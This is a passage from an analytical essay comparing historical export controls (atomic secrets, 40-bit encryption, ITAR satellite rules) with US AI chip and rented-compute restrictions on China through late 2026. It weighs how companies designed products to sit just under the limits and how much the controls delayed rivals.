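Meanwhile, the government was losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the licence rules violated freedom of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. In September the administration announced it would relax the rules, and from 14 January 2000 companies could export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the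 constitution protects source code as speech.

The order of events fits the fifth prediction, but foreign substitutes were only one of the pressures on the government. Online shops needed secure payments, software companies lobbied hard, and the court cases could have ended the controls altogether. If the government expected to lose in court, it might have loosened the controls even without foreign substitutes.

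Spies and criminals who took the trouble to install PGP had strong encryption before the 40-bit agreement existed. Ordinary foreign users relied on what came with their browsers, so most had weak encryption from Netscape's first release in December 1994 until 2000, about five years. In Commey's terms, the 40-bit limit delayed distributed defenders far more than sophisticated adversaries. The NSA could still have benefited greatly, because most targets are careless, but outsiders can't measure how much.

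In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The forecast assumed the controls would stay and customers would turn to foreign suppliers, so it doesn't measure actual losses. One actual harm came to light in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and many websites into using the old export-grade keys, which they could break with about $100 of rented computing.

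British government mathematicians discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in the early 1970s, and their agency kept it secret until 1997. American academics discovered it independently in 1976 and 1977. Unlike Flerov, they could not have inferred the secret work from a halt in publication, because the agency had never published on the subject. If a frontier developer suddenly stopped reporting its hacking tests, a rival could notice the change, as Flerov did after physicists stopped publishing in 1940. But a rival would probably not notice an unusual ability that the developer had never mentioned.

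Many people concluded from the 40-bit export limit on encryption keys that the NSA could easily break keys of that length, since it was willing to let everyone have them. Rivals could similarly infer from a published limit on AI models which abilities officials thought they could defend against.

### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, helped review the Chinese investigation. The State Department later accused both companies of passing on, without a licence, rocket expertise that could also help China build missiles. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes, by then part of Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

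Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites back to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. Exporters then needed the same kind of licence for a television satellite as for a weapon, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The rules also covered foreign products with American parts, so a European company whose satellite contained even one listed American component needed US permission to launch it from China, which the US government would not give.

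European companies therefore designed satellites to meet the control's limit of zero American content. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, sold an "ITAR-free" version of its satellites. Its Apstar 6 was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, and Chinasat 6B followed in July 2007. The control had delayed such launches by about six years.

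Satellites sold as ITAR-free may not have been entirely free of controlled American parts. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports of controlled electronics, some of which had reportedly ended up in these satellites. Thales Alenia Space then abandoned the product line. Fourteen years after the rule, doing without American parts was still harder than the label suggested.

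The best-known evidence of harm to the United States is a fall in its share of the satellite market, but people disagree about how large the fall was.

| Commonly quoted estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commercial satellite manufacturing, 1995 and 2005 | 73% | 25% |
| Share of commercial satellite manufacturing, before 1999 and about 2008 | 83% | 50% |
| Share of all satellite-manufacturing revenue, late 1990s and late 2000s | 63% | about 41% |

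These figures differ partly because some include satellites for governments, which mostly buy from their own industries. The market is also small. If companies order 20 large commercial satellites in a year, five orders change a country's share by 25 percentage points. In the first few years of the control, demand collapsed after the telecommunications bubble burst in 2000, European manufacturers merged into stronger companies, and a weak euro made their products cheaper for a while. The share probably would have fallen somewhat without the control.

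A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 instead asked companies what they had lost. Estimated sales lost to export controls were roughly $1 billion to $2 billion between 2009 and 2012. The companies had an obvious reason to overstate their losses, but at least they were counting specific lost sales.

The effect on China's missiles is harder to judge. The engineers had given their advice by 1999, so the control could prevent only further help. Chinese rockets had a long run of successful launches from late 1996, most of it after American companies had stopped helping. They might have improved faster with more help, but there is no sign that the control held them back for long.

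Congress let the president move most commercial satellites off the munitions list in January 2013, and the new rules took effect in November 2014, more than fifteen years after the original change. As it had with atomic secrets, the United States eased export controls for allies but not for its rival, and the ban on launching American satellites from China stayed in place.

### Chips since 2022

The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rules set numerical limits, so this is the easiest case for checking whether companies design products to stay just within them.

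The main number is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform in a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working with. If a chip can work with several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same result. Without the multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful just because it was using shorter numbers.

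The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second while keeping the computing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials thought these chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, so in October 2023 they removed connection speed from the rule.

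The new rule relied on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed at least an expedited licence for China if its TPP reached 2,400 and its density 1.6, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density 3.2. The density limits were meant to stop companies from selling many small, efficient chips instead of a few large ones. Nvidia clearly designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit just under the limits. It could perform 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the limit of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, just below 3.2.

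Officials may also set a limit to fit an existing product, so a product just below a limit is not always evidence of this behaviour. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, agreed to consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory was not too fast. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. AMD had launched that chip in 2024, and the bureau named it as an example of what might qualify, so officials seem to have set the limit to include it.

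Each rule came some time after the product it was meant to block. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP. Buyers could also see new rules coming, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the slow process of writing controls gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. Antitrust conditions that China imposed in 2020 also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply at once.

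### From smuggled chips to rented ones

Chinese companies also found ways around the rules, some of them plainly illegal. IFP reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody knows how much smuggling offset the controls.

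In a less clear case, Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. This opening appeared after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's global chip rule. In May 2026 the bureau said in guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

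Renting chips in someone else's data centre was the most open channel. CSET described this gap in 2023 and expected the government to deal with it within about a year, but it remained open for three. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies.

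Even remote access had a limit, because an existing rule required a licence when one Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. But an operator could serve several Chinese companies without a licence, as long as none of them used more than half.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets a much lower limit for data centres serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Their limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual ratings. About 760 H100s, each rated at about 15,800, would reach it, as would about 330 of the newer B200s. According to WilmerHale, the Biden administration's unenforced rule would have let a company import more than twice as much without a licence.

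A developer with 758 H100s could repeat the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that both the Biden administration and Beijing's October draft set, would take more than ten years if the chips worked at 40% of their maximum speed. Under the limit, a determined company could therefore still train a model like those of late 2024, but not a new frontier model.

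The obvious response is to rent just under 12 million TPP in each of many data centres. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, but twenty separate sites could still hold about 15,000 H100s between them. These sites would be useful for answering customers' questions, which computers can handle independently, but much less useful for a single training run, in which chips constantly exchange results. If the first prediction is right, many small, unconnected sites serving Chinese companies will appear over the next year.

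The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Checking this will be difficult, because the same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small the chips' share of the product. The satellite rules treated American parts the same way, and European companies responded by removing them. Data-centre operators will find it harder to replace American chips for now, since no foreign supplier makes chips as good in large numbers.

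Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the full effects are not yet visible. Four days before Washington announced the rule, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing power abroad. This was another attempt to stockpile, this time through rental contracts.

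The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian data centres looked for American customers. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. If the control caused the fall, data centres in countries like Malaysia are losing income while American developers get slightly cheaper computing. But a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed was unsettling the market at the same time, and the figures come from a start-up that is building an exchange for computing power.

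### What the chip controls delayed

The controls look very effective when measured by computing power. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, which IFP warned against, would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and on how developers use the newest chips.

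The gap between models is much smaller. The leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by about four to seven months on hacking tasks. Stockpiles, smuggling, rented chips, distillation and more efficient training help explain why the lag is so short despite a large shortage of chips. The lag doesn't measure how much the controls delayed Chinese developers, because without them those developers might have trailed by two months or been ahead.

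The drawbacks are easier to see. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. China retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In July 2025 the United States dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

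That exchange also counts against the fifth prediction. The United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026. It loosened the controls before good substitutes had spread; IFP expected even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. The government wanted concessions from China, and some supporters of the sales hoped to discourage substitutes by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Ten months later it tightened the rules on rented computing, although Chinese chips had since become more widely available.

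The second prediction also fits the chip case poorly. China, the target, built its own chips, while the Netherlands and Japan imposed their own controls. Most allies never lost access to American chips, so they had little reason to replace them. That may change for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which now need licences because Washington thinks buyers there might pass chips on. American companies in those countries are exempt if they file reports, which gives them an advantage over local rivals. Singapore was still studying the rule when Garekar (2026) reported on it in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

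### Why the cases are weak evidence

All four cases are famous, and controls often become famous by failing. A control that quietly delayed a weapon for thirty years would attract few books. Suppose governments impose 100 controls and 80 of them work. If historians write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers will know of ten failures and eight successes, and will think that most controls fail.

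The Dutch restriction on selling China the most advanced chip-making machines may be such a success. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, it should in principle prevent China from making the smallest and most efficient chips. Only one company sells machines this advanced, and they are hard to smuggle because each is the size of a bus. Counting the restriction as a separate case would make controls look more effective than the case of chips alone does.

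It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the controls, so responses that fit the predictions may have had other causes. Britain might have built a bomb anyway, European satellite makers might have won customers anyway, and China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2014, eight years before the main restrictions. The best evidence is details that only the rule can explain, such as a 40-bit key or a TPP of 2,368, which nobody would choose for engineering reasons.

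The predictions were also made after these cases had happened. Anyone who writes about export controls has heard of PGP and ITAR-free satellites, and can easily choose predictions that these cases confirm. The November 2026 rule is a fairer test because most of its effects are still to come.

A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium as well as knowledge, so a state that had every atomic secret still needed years to build factories. An encryption program such as PGP is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Published model weights can be copied in the same way, but running the largest published models takes expensive chips, which are a physical requirement like the bomb's uranium.

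The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, so a closer precedent is the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Users could already correct much of the error by then, which supports the fifth prediction. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, because it wanted one that no foreign government could degrade or turn off. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 16 years after the restriction ended. An ally's response to an AI restriction might also come after the restriction ends, but developers would release several generations of AI models in the time Galileo took.

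The largest difference between the historical cases and frontier AI is speed. Britain took six years to replace what it had lost in 1946, and the weapon it built was still useful. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, then after six years (nine halvings), matching an old model would take about a 500th of the original computing power. A six-month delay may matter a great deal for a frontier model and hardly at all for a bomb, so the lengths of the historical delays don't directly apply to AI.

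### The predictions against the outcomes

The first prediction fits best where a rule sets a numerical limit and a company can still profit from selling below it. The evidence for the third comes almost entirely from the Flerov case. The fourth holds to some extent in every case, but often through spying or smuggling, which take more time and money than reading a journal or placing an order, so the controls probably stopped some of the flow. The fifth depends on who has the substitute. The United States loosened its controls on bombs and satellites for allies and kept them for rivals, but it loosened its chip controls for the rival itself, mainly as part of a bargain.

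| | Atomic weapons | Encryption | Satellites | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms design to the limit | Not tested, since nobody sold bombs | Yes, 40-bit browsers | Yes, no listed American parts | Yes, the H800 and the H20 |
| Allies build their own | Yes, though Britain had already begun | Yes, at least 167 strong foreign products | Yes, ITAR-free satellites | No, China did |
| Rivals read silence as information | Yes, but the effect is uncertain | No, nobody noticed the British secret | No evidence | No evidence |
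| Leaks move to an open channel | Yes, to spies and an official report | Yes, to the internet and printed books | Partly, to European suppliers | Yes, to subsidiaries and rented chips |
| Controls loosen as substitutes spread | For Britain in 1958, never for the Soviet Union | Yes, in 2000, with help from the courts | For allies in 2014, not for China | No, they loosened early and then partly tightened |
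| Delay | Soviet bomb four years after the American one; British bomb six years after the cut-off | None for determined users, about five years for ordinary ones | About six years for one route to Chinese launches | Unknown; Chinese models trail by months |
| Main known cost | Nearly £100 million of British spending by 1951 | Weak security abroad, with flaws that lasted until 2015 | Perhaps $1–2 billion in lost sales, 2009–2012 | A $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia, and Chinese retaliation |
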